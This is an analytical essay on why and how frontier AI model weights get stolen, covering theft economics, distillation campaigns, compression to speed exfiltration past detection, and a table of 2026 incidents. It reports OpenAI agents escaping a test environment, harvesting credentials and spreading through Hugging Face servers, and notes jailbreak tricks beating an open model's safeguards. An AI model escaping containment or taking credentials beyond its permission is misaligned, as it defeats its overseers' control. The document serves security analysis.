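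Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* covers most of the uses for stolen weights. Banerjee doubts that thieves could make much money from these uses, but sees "decent value" in stealing an unreleased model if it can speed up AI research. The post is short and, Banerjee says, hastily written, but much of it can be checked against figures from 2026.

### Saving the cost of training

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, has a simple method for pricing a training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

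cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assume an Nvidia H800 chip that has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They also assume that most training achieves 15 to 35 percent of that peak, a share called utilization. With those figures, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs roughly $120 million to $560 million. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, uses chips less efficiently and would raise the cost.

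Recent frontier models may cost less than that. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) forecast that the largest runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027. In July 2026, the most expensive run in Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier* still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4.

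But the final run is only a small part of what a developer spends. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only 9.6 percent went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu found that the share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. So a thief who takes a finished model gets the product of perhaps five to ten times as much computing as the final run used.

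A thief who could never have spent $5 billion doesn't save that much by stealing the weights, so they may be worth less to it. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in the year it disclosed, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Stealing a model would have saved each company less than that in a year, because it would still have needed its own research to build the next one.

### Selling access, selling the files, or giving them away

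A thief could sell access to a stolen frontier model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion, so a thief who captured a thousandth of it would take in more than $65 million a year. Banerjee thinks that a country like Russia couldn't compete, because it has too few chips and would pay more to serve each customer. The scale of Anthropic's spending supports this. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

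The price of open-weight models further limits what a thief can earn. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* reported that one open model scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a common index and cost 30 percent as much. A company that wants something cheaper than Claude can buy that legally. A thief also can't advertise widely without risking discovery. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to react to a secret passphrase, then try the phrase on any service it suspects.

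Banerjee allows one exception, a stolen model that nobody can buy from its owner. Even then, Banerjee expects the owner to release the model and undercut the thief. But an owner that is holding a model back on purpose might not release it. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders at first because of its hacking ability. A thief with such a model might have customers the owner would refuse to serve at any price.

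A thief who sells the files themselves doesn't need servers. Banerjee guesses that a government might pay $100 million or more for them, but assumes that only countries competing to build the most advanced AI would be interested. Banerjee also gives reasons to doubt that even they would pay that much. Open-weight models are almost as good, the buyer couldn't profit from selling access either, and having the weights doesn't show the buyer how to build a better model.

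Extortion may be a criminal's best use of stolen weights, though it isn't on Banerjee's list. The developer wants its weights kept private more than any outsider wants to buy them, and the thief doesn't have to run the model. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites the US Justice Department's estimate that the hacking group Scattered Spider took part in over 100 intrusions that led to more than $100 million in ransom payments. That averages around $1 million per intrusion, including those where the victim paid nothing. A frontier developer might pay far more to keep its weights private, but there is no comparable record of one doing so.

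Some people might publish the weights because they believe powerful AI should be free to everyone. They would need no buyer and no servers, so nearly all the limits on the weights' commercial value would not apply to them. Banerjee thinks states would avoid publishing because it would expose the theft and harm them diplomatically, and doubts that idealistic hackers could get in. An employee who shares the ideology would find that easier. Publication would also make the weights almost worthless to every other thief.

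### Use without safeguards

Some thieves want a model for uses its developer would not allow. Banerjee mentions mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development. Nevo disagreed when Rodriguez and Harris raised the idea that this value fades as newer models appear. A model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better one comes out.

Nevo is right about the danger to everyone else, but a thief has less reason to steal a model if a free one can do the same job. In hacking, a free model can already do much of that job. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could build complete exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The researchers work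 for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but a US government testing center also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

Mozilla publishes the code for its security fixes before the fixes reach all Firefox users, so an attacker can study a fix to work out the flaw. Researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 do this for six versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 in computing for each (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The resulting attack could read files and steal saved passwords from anyone who loaded a web page. A criminal who wants an AI model for that kind of work can use GLM-5.3 and has little reason to steal one from Anthropic.

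That leaves the dangerous abilities that only the closed models have. They matter a great deal for security policy, but they are a much smaller set than everything a frontier model can do without safeguards.

### How quickly the advantage fades

The gap between closed and open models sets a rough time limit on the value of a released model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached an open model's score on an index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

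The gap had been only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4. It grows each day until another open model comes out, so the three-month figure depends partly on when Raschka measured it. Mozilla estimates an average of about four months. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for GLM-5.3. Uren reports that the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months in July, depending on the ability.

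As an invented example, suppose a stolen model's advantage over the best free one is worth $20 million a month at first and falls steadily to zero over three months. A thief who could use the model immediately would gain $30 million, while one who needed two months to copy the weights and get the model running would gain only about $3 million. If the advantage took seven months to disappear, the same two thieves would gain $70 million and about $36 million. The four extra months multiply the slower thief's gain by about eleven and slightly more than double the faster thief's.

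Speed is a problem for the most capable attackers too, since an OC4 operation can last a year. A team that starts when a model comes out could finish after a free equivalent exists. The team would do better to get into the developer's network, stay there, and take whatever model is newest. Banerjee also notes that a theft might prompt developers to tighten security so much that the attacker gets only one chance, but wouldn't be surprised if attackers got many.

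An attacker with one chance to steal a model has to decide how long to wait. If the defenders have a 10 percent chance each month of finding the intruder, the intruder has a 73 percent chance of lasting three months (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). Waiting three months for the next model is then worthwhile if it is at least 37 percent more valuable than the current one. With models improving as fast as they did in 2026, the next model could easily be worth that much more to an attacker who wants the best.

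All of this depends on developers continuing to release good open models. In July, Uren expected the flood of them to end soon, because both the American and Chinese governments were considering restrictions. Mozilla reported in September that the American government had debated a ban and decided against it. Strong open models came out in both November and December. Supporters of a ban ought to consider that stopping the releases would let closed models keep their advantage for longer, which would make them more attractive to steal.

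### Distillation is a cheaper way to catch up

A rival can also distill some of a closed model's abilities from its answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of doing this since at least late 2024. They say the six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

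The companies allegedly spread their requests over many routes so that no single provider could see the whole campaign. They used cloud platforms, services that combine many models, and "transfer stations," a gray market of intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. They also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, software switched to another.

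The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and gives them much shorter development times and lower costs. They call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

There are reasons to be cautious about how much distillation explains. Uren quotes Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, as doubting that Kimi K3's performance "can be explained away by distillation," even though Ball's employer would have an interest in the opposite view. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. That may be a drafting error, and it doesn't undermine the general accusation,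 which matches Anthropic's own.

Even if distillation explains only part of the progress, it is very cheap compared with a break-in. Ten billion tokens would cost $100,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million, which is 1 percent of the budget ceiling for an OC4 operation. The usual penalty is a closed account, though American officials have threatened sanctions. A rival with its own chips and engineers can get much of the benefit of theft this way, although it still has to pay for training and its copy will be worse than the original.

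The agencies want American developers to detect such campaigns, share information about them, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. If those measures work, they could make stealing weights more attractive, because a company that can no longer learn from Claude's answers has more reason to want Claude's weights.

### A country short of chips

Some people argue that the countries with the fewest chips have the most to gain. The forecasting question *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights*, from the prediction site Manifold, sets out the case for Russia. Russia can't make advanced AI chips and has to rely on smuggling or on exports from China, so it has little hope of training a frontier model. If it stole one, it could skip training and use its scarce chips entirely to run copies. (The market's forecast was 50 percent by 2030, but almost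 nobody had bet on it.)

A country with 10,000 chips of the kind in Denain and Wu's formula, running at 25 percent utilization, would need all of them for about 15 months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If it also had to do experiments in the same proportion as OpenAI in 2024, the whole project would take more than 13 years. Stealing the weights would let it skip both the training run and the experiments.

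The number of chips a country has limits how many copies of a stolen model it can run. If each copy takes 32 chips, a country with 10,000 chips can run 312 copies, although each can handle several tasks at once. That could be plenty for a hacking unit or a team of weapons designers, but it would not do much for a national economy. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, which leaves 18 percent for all other countries combined.

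A stronger reply seems to be that the same country can already run Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same chips for free. If it stole a released model, each of its 312 copies would be about three months more advanced, or six or seven months more advanced at hacking. That would be of some value to an intelligence agency, but Russia would still be short of chips. The original argument works better for an unreleased model, or if good open-weight models disappear.

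### Stolen designs and finished models

Military history might suggest that stolen technology is of limited use. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that modern weapons have become too complex for rivals to copy by spying. They compare Germany's attempt to match the British navy before the First World War with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters, and conclude that imitation has become much harder.

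Andrea Gilli told Gady (2019) that much of the knowledge needed to build an advanced weapon is tacit. It is spread among thousands of people who learned it through experience, and no blueprint contains it all. Tiny errors, such as an impurity in a turbine blade or a cooling hole of slightly the wrong diameter, can be fatal. Mauro Gilli said that China had worked on aircraft engines since the 1980s and invested more than $20 billion in the previous decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. The Gillis said that determination can't replace years of practice, in reply to the most common objection, that a determined government would find a way.

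Most of this argument doesn't apply to model weights, because they are the finished product. Someone who steals a fighter jet's design still has to build the jet, which is a long and difficult project, but stolen weights need no manufacturing. Every copy is exact, so there are no impurities to worry about. Running the model efficiently takes skill, but engineers all over the world have practiced that on open-weight models.

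The Gillis argument applies much better to the next model. Banerjee expects stolen weights to reveal the architecture and little else about how the developer made them. A model trained on its developer's internal documents might repeat some of the company's secrets when asked, though a reader of Banerjee's post doubted this would work with current models. Banerjee also points out that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the methods too. Without those methods, and people who understand them, the thief has an excellent model that becomes more outdated every month. East Germany was in a similar position with its stolen electronics.

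### Models that nobody else can use

Open-weight equivalents, distillation and cheap legal access limit the value of a stolen model that is already on the market, but they matter much less for one that its developer uses only internally. Nobody can buy access to such a model, and rivals can't distill it without its answers. If it is three months from release and open models trail released ones by three months, a thief would have it for six months before a free equivalent arrived.

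*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, charts the progress of the company's models. 机器之心 reports that the charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored clearly higher than Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. A similar chart from OpenAI included an unreleased model from November. Raschka's three-month gap is between public models only, so the gap between open models and these companies' internal models is probably larger.

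Banerjee's main reason for wanting such a model is AI research. If a stolen model made the thief's researchers five times as fast, they would do 30 months of work in six months and gain two years. But if half of the work is waiting for experiments to finish, and the model speeds up only the other half, the overall speed rises by a factor of only 1.67. The researchers would then do 10 months of work in six and gain four months. Since experiments take most of a developer's research computing, a country with many chips would gain much more from this use than Russia would.

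This part of Banerjee's argument holds up well. The argument is weakest where it says that an unreleased model may not be worth much unless it speeds up AI research, because recent models have other abilities that governments want. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the encryption methods that internet security relies on. The flaws don't affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

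An intelligence agency would pay a great deal for a way to read other countries' encrypted messages. The companies haven't disclosed whether their findings would allow that in practice. If they would, a spy could steal the written findings, which may fit in a short document and require no chips to use, or the model, which might find the same weaknesses again along with new ones. The document is the better target for the known weaknesses, so the discovery raises the value of access to the developer's network even more than the value of its weights.

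This value will also fade. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and the US government is urging everyone else to hurry. Other researchers could find the same weaknesses independently. But a spy agency that has stored encrypted messages might still want to read them years later, and every such agency now knows from the announcement which companies to look at. The two companies have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and exact dates.

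### Value by attacker and type of model

The ratings below are rough judgments of what each attacker would gain, before subtracting the cost and risk of the theft. The table omits open-weight models because nobody needs to steal them. A specialized model here means a closed model built for a narrower purpose, such as designing proteins or reading medical scans.

| Attacker | Released frontier model | Unreleased frontier model | Specialized model |
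|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Low: too large for them to run, with free models close behind | Low, apart from the fame of having stolen it | Low to moderate: small enough to run, but hard to sell |
| Criminal groups | Moderate: mostly for extortion | High: a larger ransom, and perhaps hacking abilities that no free model has | Moderate: quick to copy, and the owner may pay |
| Rival developers | Low to moderate: distillation provides part of the benefit more cheaply | High: months of progress, and faster research | High for a direct competitor, low for others |
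| States with many chips | Moderate: a lead of a few months | Very high: faster AI research, hacking and intelligence work | High if the model has military or industrial uses |
| States short of chips | Moderate: better than they could train, but free models run on the same chips | High for hacking and intelligence, much lower for AI research | Moderate to high: cheap to run |
| People who want to publish the weights | High to them, with no money involved | Very high to them, for the same reason | Low: little public attention |

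## How weights can be reached, and what has been taken so far

An attacker who values a model highly still needs a way to reach its files and take them. How easy that is depends largely on ordinary business decisions: how many machines hold the weights, which employees can read them, who owns the data centers, and whether customers can use the model over the internet. Developers make most of these decisions for reasons unrelated to security, just as the American families in Cohen and Felson's study left their houses empty to go to work.

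### Copies, staff and suppliers

A developer usually has few copies of a model at first and many later. During training, the developer saves the weights at intervals so a crash doesn't waste weeks of work, and researchers load some of these saved versions to test them. After release, the developer puts the finished model on enough servers to handle its customers' requests. Encryption protects the files in storage, but chips ordinarily have to calculate with the decrypted numbers, so each running copy is only as safe as the machine it runs on.

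A model tends to be worth most to a thief before its release, when the fewest machines hold it. By the time it runs in many data centers, free models have started to catch up. A developer can therefore concentrate its protection on a few copies in the months before release, but that is also when its researchers are testing the model and want easy access to it.

Most employees need to use a model but don't need to copy its files. Suppose 2,000 people at a company use its model every day, and 40 of them maintain the software that trains and runs it. Only those 40 have much reason to read the weights. If the company lets all 2,000 read them, it gains very little, and 50 times as many people are in a position to steal them.

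The same distinction applies to outsiders. A customer who receives only the model's answers can at most distill the model, but a research partner who receives the weight files can pass them on to anyone.

When a developer rents data centers, the provider's technicians, administrators and software can also expose the weights. Renting can still improve security for a small developer, which may get better guards and monitoring from a large cloud company than it could afford by itself. A large developer that spreads its model over several providers has to trust all of them, because a thief needs to breach only the least secure one.

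A break-in at one of an AI company's suppliers can reveal passwords, staff names or details of the company's internal systems, even if the supplier never handles the weights. These suppliers include the firms that provide its payroll, sales and recruitment software, and any contractors it hires to rate its model's answers.

An online service also has to accept messages from strangers and send back answers at all hours, so the developer can't simply cut its servers off from the internet. Shutting down after an alarm is expensive too. Anthropic's revenue of more than $65 billion a year comes to about $180 million a day. If an alarm had a 10 percent chance of being a real theft, and a day's shutdown would certainly stop it, the shutdown would be worth the lost revenue only if the theft would cost more than $1.8 billion. A developer can often isolate part of its service instead, but its security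 team will still feel pressure to keep ambiguous alarms from interrupting the business.

### File size and transfer time

Larger models are harder to steal because they take longer to copy. A frontier model of two terabytes takes hours to copy over a fast connection and weeks over a slow one. A specialized model with seven billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, and a thief could copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about two minutes.

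Even a frontier model may be easier to move than its size suggests, because a thief could shrink the files first. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) conclude that compression could cut the transfer time from months to days. They assume that the thief already controls a server holding readable weights and wants to avoid notice. The transfer time T, in days, is then the size of the files divided by how much can leave each day without attracting attention. If defenders have a fixed chance p of noticing each day, the thief's chance of finishing is:

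(1 − p)ᵀ

Brown and colleagues set p, the daily chance that the defenders notice the theft, at 0.1 percent. At that rate, compressing the weights so that the transfer takes four days instead of 120 raises the thief's chance of finishing only from 89 to 99.6 percent. If p were 3 percent, the same compression would raise the thief's chance from about 3 to 89 percent. Compression therefore helps a thief much more against a watchful developer than against a careless one.

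The transfer time also depends on how much data the service normally sends out. The reduction from months to days applies to a service that produces images as well as text. For a text-only service, the paper's assumptions imply a transfer of about six months even after compression, because normal outgoing traffic is much smaller.

No one has observed a theft like this. The figures describe an imagined attack on a model about the size of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters, and assume the thief can compress the files 32-fold. The experiments used much smaller open models. One with 1.5 billion parameters lost less than two points on a standard knowledge test when compressed to roughly a fourteenth of its size. Another, with seven billion parameters, fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about a tenth of its size, on a test where guessing would score about 25 percent. The comparison isn't quite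 fair, because the team used far less data to restore the larger model's abilities.

Brown and colleagues suggest that very large models may be easier to compress, but they measured how closely the compressed numbers match the originals and didn't fully test what the largest models could still do after compression. Developers also often run their models at a half or a quarter of full size already, so a thief who copied one of those versions would gain less from compressing it further. The detection formula leaves out the computing that the thief would have to do on the developer's own servers, which the defenders might notice. A developer would be unwise to treat file size as its main protection, but the paper doesn't establish that a thief could shrink a frontier model that much and keep its frontier capabilities.

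### The public record

The table below lists the best-known incidents. In the first three, weights left the control of the company that made them, while the others involved the loss of something other than weights.

| Victim | Who did it | Route | What got out | Weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Unknown intruder | Break-in to code repositories | Image model and source code | Yes |
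| Meta, March 2023 | Unknown, apparently an approved recipient | Files that Meta shared with researchers | The LLaMA models | Yes |
| Mistral, January 2024 | A customer's employee | Early-access copy | An older model, in compressed form | Yes |
| Google, 2022–2023 | Linwei Ding, an engineer | Uploads to a personal account | Over 2,000 pages of trade secrets | No |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Nobody: the company's own mistake | A public software release | Source code of a coding tool | No |
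| Anthropic, April 2026 | Members of an online forum | Information from a contractor's breach | Use of an unreleased model | No |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's AI agents | Data-processing systems | Credentials and some internal data | No |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An engineer, according to prosecutors | A recording device in an office | Possibly conversations | No sign of it |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Cathedral, a security startup | Suppliers' business software | Salaries, messages and meeting transcripts | No |

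### Three models that got out

NovelAI, a small company that sells AI tools for writing stories and making pictures, had launched its image generator only days before the model was stolen. The company said that someone had broken into its account on GitHub, a code-storage service, and into other repositories. The model then spread through file-sharing networks.

The stolen model was a version of Stable Diffusion, a free image model, that NovelAI had trained further to draw in the style of Japanese animation. Since the general-purpose model was already available, the thief gained only NovelAI's adaptation. That was enough to make the files popular, because they were only a few gigabytes and ran on a good gaming computer. NovelAI had none of the protection that a frontier developer gets from the size of its models and the cost of running them.

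Meta's LLaMA weights leaked without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered them to researchers who applied, and about a week later somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 gigabytes, which is awkward for a home user but easy to share. Meta had agreed to give the files to many people, and a single recipient was enough to make them public. Meta evidently decided it could accept this, because it released the next version to almost anyone that July.

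In Mistral's case, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had distributed quite openly. The watermark may have helped Mistral recognize the model, but the company couldn't recall the files.

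The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The leaks from Meta and Mistral fit that finding if theft means taking files without permission. The people who published those models had no right to do so, but they or their employers had been given the files legitimately.

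The NovelAI case is harder to reconcile with the review's finding. An outsider broke in and took the weights, which is weight theft by any normal definition. The most likely explanation is that the review covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and an image generator for a single style is a poor fit. The finding doesn't show that nobody has ever stolen weights.

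We know about all three cases because somebody published the files. A criminal who sold weights privately, or a government that ran them in its own data center, would have good reason to keep quiet. We may therefore learn a lot from the public cases about people who want to share models, but almost nothing about those who want to use them secretly.

### Insiders who took something else

The best-documented insider case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During this time he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and he later founded a company, Zhisuan. In December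 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to a personal computer.

The documents covered Google's large-scale computing platform and, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported, AI chip technology. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. A finished model would not have served that plan. The two thousand pages of text were also perhaps a millionth to a hundred-thousandth the size of a frontier model, so limits on outgoing traffic would hardly have slowed the uploads.

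In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August a federal judge threw out some of the convictions, finding that the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The trade-secret convictions remained. Business Today (2026) reports a sentence of one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

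Economic espionage can bring 15 years in prison, but prosecutors have to link the theft to a foreign government. In Ding's case they failed to do so, even though he had applied to a Chinese government-sponsored talent program. An engineer weighing a similar theft might now expect a much smaller penalty than the maximum. But prison isn't the only deterrent, since Ding also spent more than two years under prosecution and will have trouble finding another job in the field.

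The US government has since tried to punish the theft's financial backers as well. In October 2026 it sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese firm that invests in startups. China Money Network reports that the sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of these entities' equity or debt. An investor in China is unlikely to be imprisoned in the US but may care about losing American investors, so sanctions could affect people whom US police can't arrest.

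Three San Jose engineers face charges similar to Ding's. In the Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, prosecutors accuse them of conspiring to steal secrets from Google and other firms, and of moving confidential data to places that included Iran. These allegations concern trade secrets rather than model weights.

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes a criminal complaint alleging that an OpenAI engineer had been near the room about six times in September without permission to use it. The room had no camera when the device was placed. OpenAI added one, and the FBI says it recorded the engineer checking behind the television. Police arrested him on October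 9, and OpenAI fired him. He first appeared in court on October 13, charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations.

OpenAI saw no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. A microphone could have captured research plans or a training method short enough to explain in a meeting, but not the trillion numbers that make up a model's weights. The complaint doesn't explain what the engineer wanted with the recordings or whether anyone else was involved, so the case could be espionage for a competitor or a state, or something more personal.

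The allegations fit routine activity theory closely. A person with a reason to be in the building allegedly found a room that nobody was watching, and the attempt ended once OpenAI put a guardian there. An outside hacker could not have exploited that gap, and most of the security measures on OpenAI's servers would not have closed it.

### What 2026 added

Incidents in 2026 revealed several new routes to weights, but none of those described here led to a confirmed loss of weights. In the first, in March, Anthropic mistakenly included a debugging file of about 60 megabytes in a public release of Claude Code, its programming tool. Digital Applied, a digital agency, reports that the file made it possible to reconstruct 512,000 lines of source code, and that copies spread within hours. A company could accidentally release the weights of a small specialized model in the same way, though a mistake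 like this is unlikely with two terabytes of weights.

In April, a group from a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration. It used information from an earlier breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Tom's Hardware reports that the members gave the model only simple tasks, such as creating websites, to avoid Anthropic's attention.

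The group used an exclusive model without needing to copy it or own a server. For many thieves, that would be better than stealing the weights, which may partly explain why weight thefts are scarce. But because the model stayed on the developer's machines, Anthropic could watch what the group did and shut it out.

The attacker that breached Hugging Face in July fits none of RAND's categories well. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had entered through the company's data-processing systems, collected credentials and spread through several internal groups of servers over a weekend. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

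Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models, which had broken out of a testing environment, were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent," according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI later found that the agents had also entered its own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and that OpenAI staff had noticed in late May that models were getting onto the internet without permission. A security alert followed on June 27, but the responders decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI has acknowledged that its response was inadequate.

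Most of the models on Hugging Face are free to download, so the breach was a poor opportunity for a weight thief. It is more worrying as evidence about OpenAI, a frontier developer, where a program obtained credentials it should not have had and people who saw warning signs let it continue. An attacker needs credentials for many of the routes to weights. Comparing an attacker's costs and rewards also helps little here, because no person had decided that Hugging Face was worth attacking.

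In October, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's cost-cutting team DOGE, told Anthropic that the startup's AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems. The agents had been running for less than 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) and other news reports. They got in through flaws in software that Anthropic buys from other companies. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists the affected systems as those for sales, human resources and IT.

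The exposed material included meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages, according to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026). Anthropic said the intrusion had not compromised weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had blocked the access the same day, and that Cathedral was exaggerating the implications for national security.

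Cathedral sells security and Anthropic has to keep its customers' trust, so each had an interest in its own version of events. Still, they agree on the main facts, which suggest that getting into a frontier developer's business software can be quick and cheap but leaves an attacker far from obtaining its weights. The intrusion would have been more useful to a patient attacker than to one who wanted to steal something quickly, because salary records and private messages could help a spy work out which employees have access to the weights and which of them are unhappy or short of money.

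### What the cases reveal about routes and victims

Many of these incidents involved trusted people or suppliers. A recipient or a recipient's employee apparently released the LLaMA and Mistral models, insiders took or allegedly sought secrets at Google and OpenAI, and the way into Anthropic was twice through a supplier. Only the NovelAI theft fits the popular image of a hacker breaking in and taking the model. A developer that defended mainly against that kind of break-in would have been unprepared for most of these incidents.

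The three victims that lost weights were a small company and two companies that had chosen to share their files. The largest closed developers lost documents, code, credentials or the use of a model. They may protect their weights better than everything else they own, but documents are also smaller and more useful to someone like Ding, and several intruders had no evident interest in weights. Cathedral wanted to demonstrate a weakness, and the Mythos group apparently wanted to try a new model. We can't judge from these intrusions how a serious attempt to steal weights would have fared.

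Anthropic was the victim in three of the nine incidents, but that is weak evidence that it is easier to steal from than its competitors. It is famous, many outsiders are curious about it, and journalists report its mistakes. A less prominent developer could have had the same accidents without anyone writing about them.

A table of nine incidents can show that a route exists but not how often attackers use it, partly because a rate estimated from so few cases is very imprecise. Suppose 20 companies had weights worth stealing for four years, or 80 company-years in total. One theft in that time would suggest a yearly risk of 1.25 percent for each company, but the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.03 to 7 percent.

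The number of companies is also a guess. Thousands of small firms have adapted a model for their own purposes, as NovelAI did. If the count should be 1,000 companies instead of 20, the estimated risk is 50 times lower.

Even if the largest developers had gone 80 company-years without a theft, the true yearly risk could still be as high as 3.7 percent at the same level of confidence. That assumes every theft becomes public. If only one in five does, the limit rises to about 19 percent, and the share that becomes public may well be lower for thefts by states. A developer can't tell from these figures whether to expect a serious attempt on its weights once a decade or several times a year.

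## Who guards the weights, and whether guarding works

OpenAI's conference room had no guardian until the company installed a camera and somebody checked the recording. Model weights have several possible guardians: the developer's security team, its cloud provider, colleagues who notice something odd, police and intelligence agencies, and the threat that a government will retaliate. They are good at different things, as these rough judgments show:

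| Guardian | Can stop | Can detect | Can deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security team | Amateurs and most criminals | Slow copying, strange logins, unapproved software | Attackers who fear exposing their tools |
| Cloud provider | Intruders in its buildings and shared systems | Methods already used on its other customers | Few attackers |
| Colleagues | A lone insider who needs approval | Odd requests and behavior | Insiders who fear being noticed |
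| Police and intelligence agencies | People they can arrest in time | Foreign operations, by spying on the spies | Insiders, and criminals within reach |
| Threat of retaliation | Nobody | Nothing | States, if they expect to be identified |

### What each guardian can do

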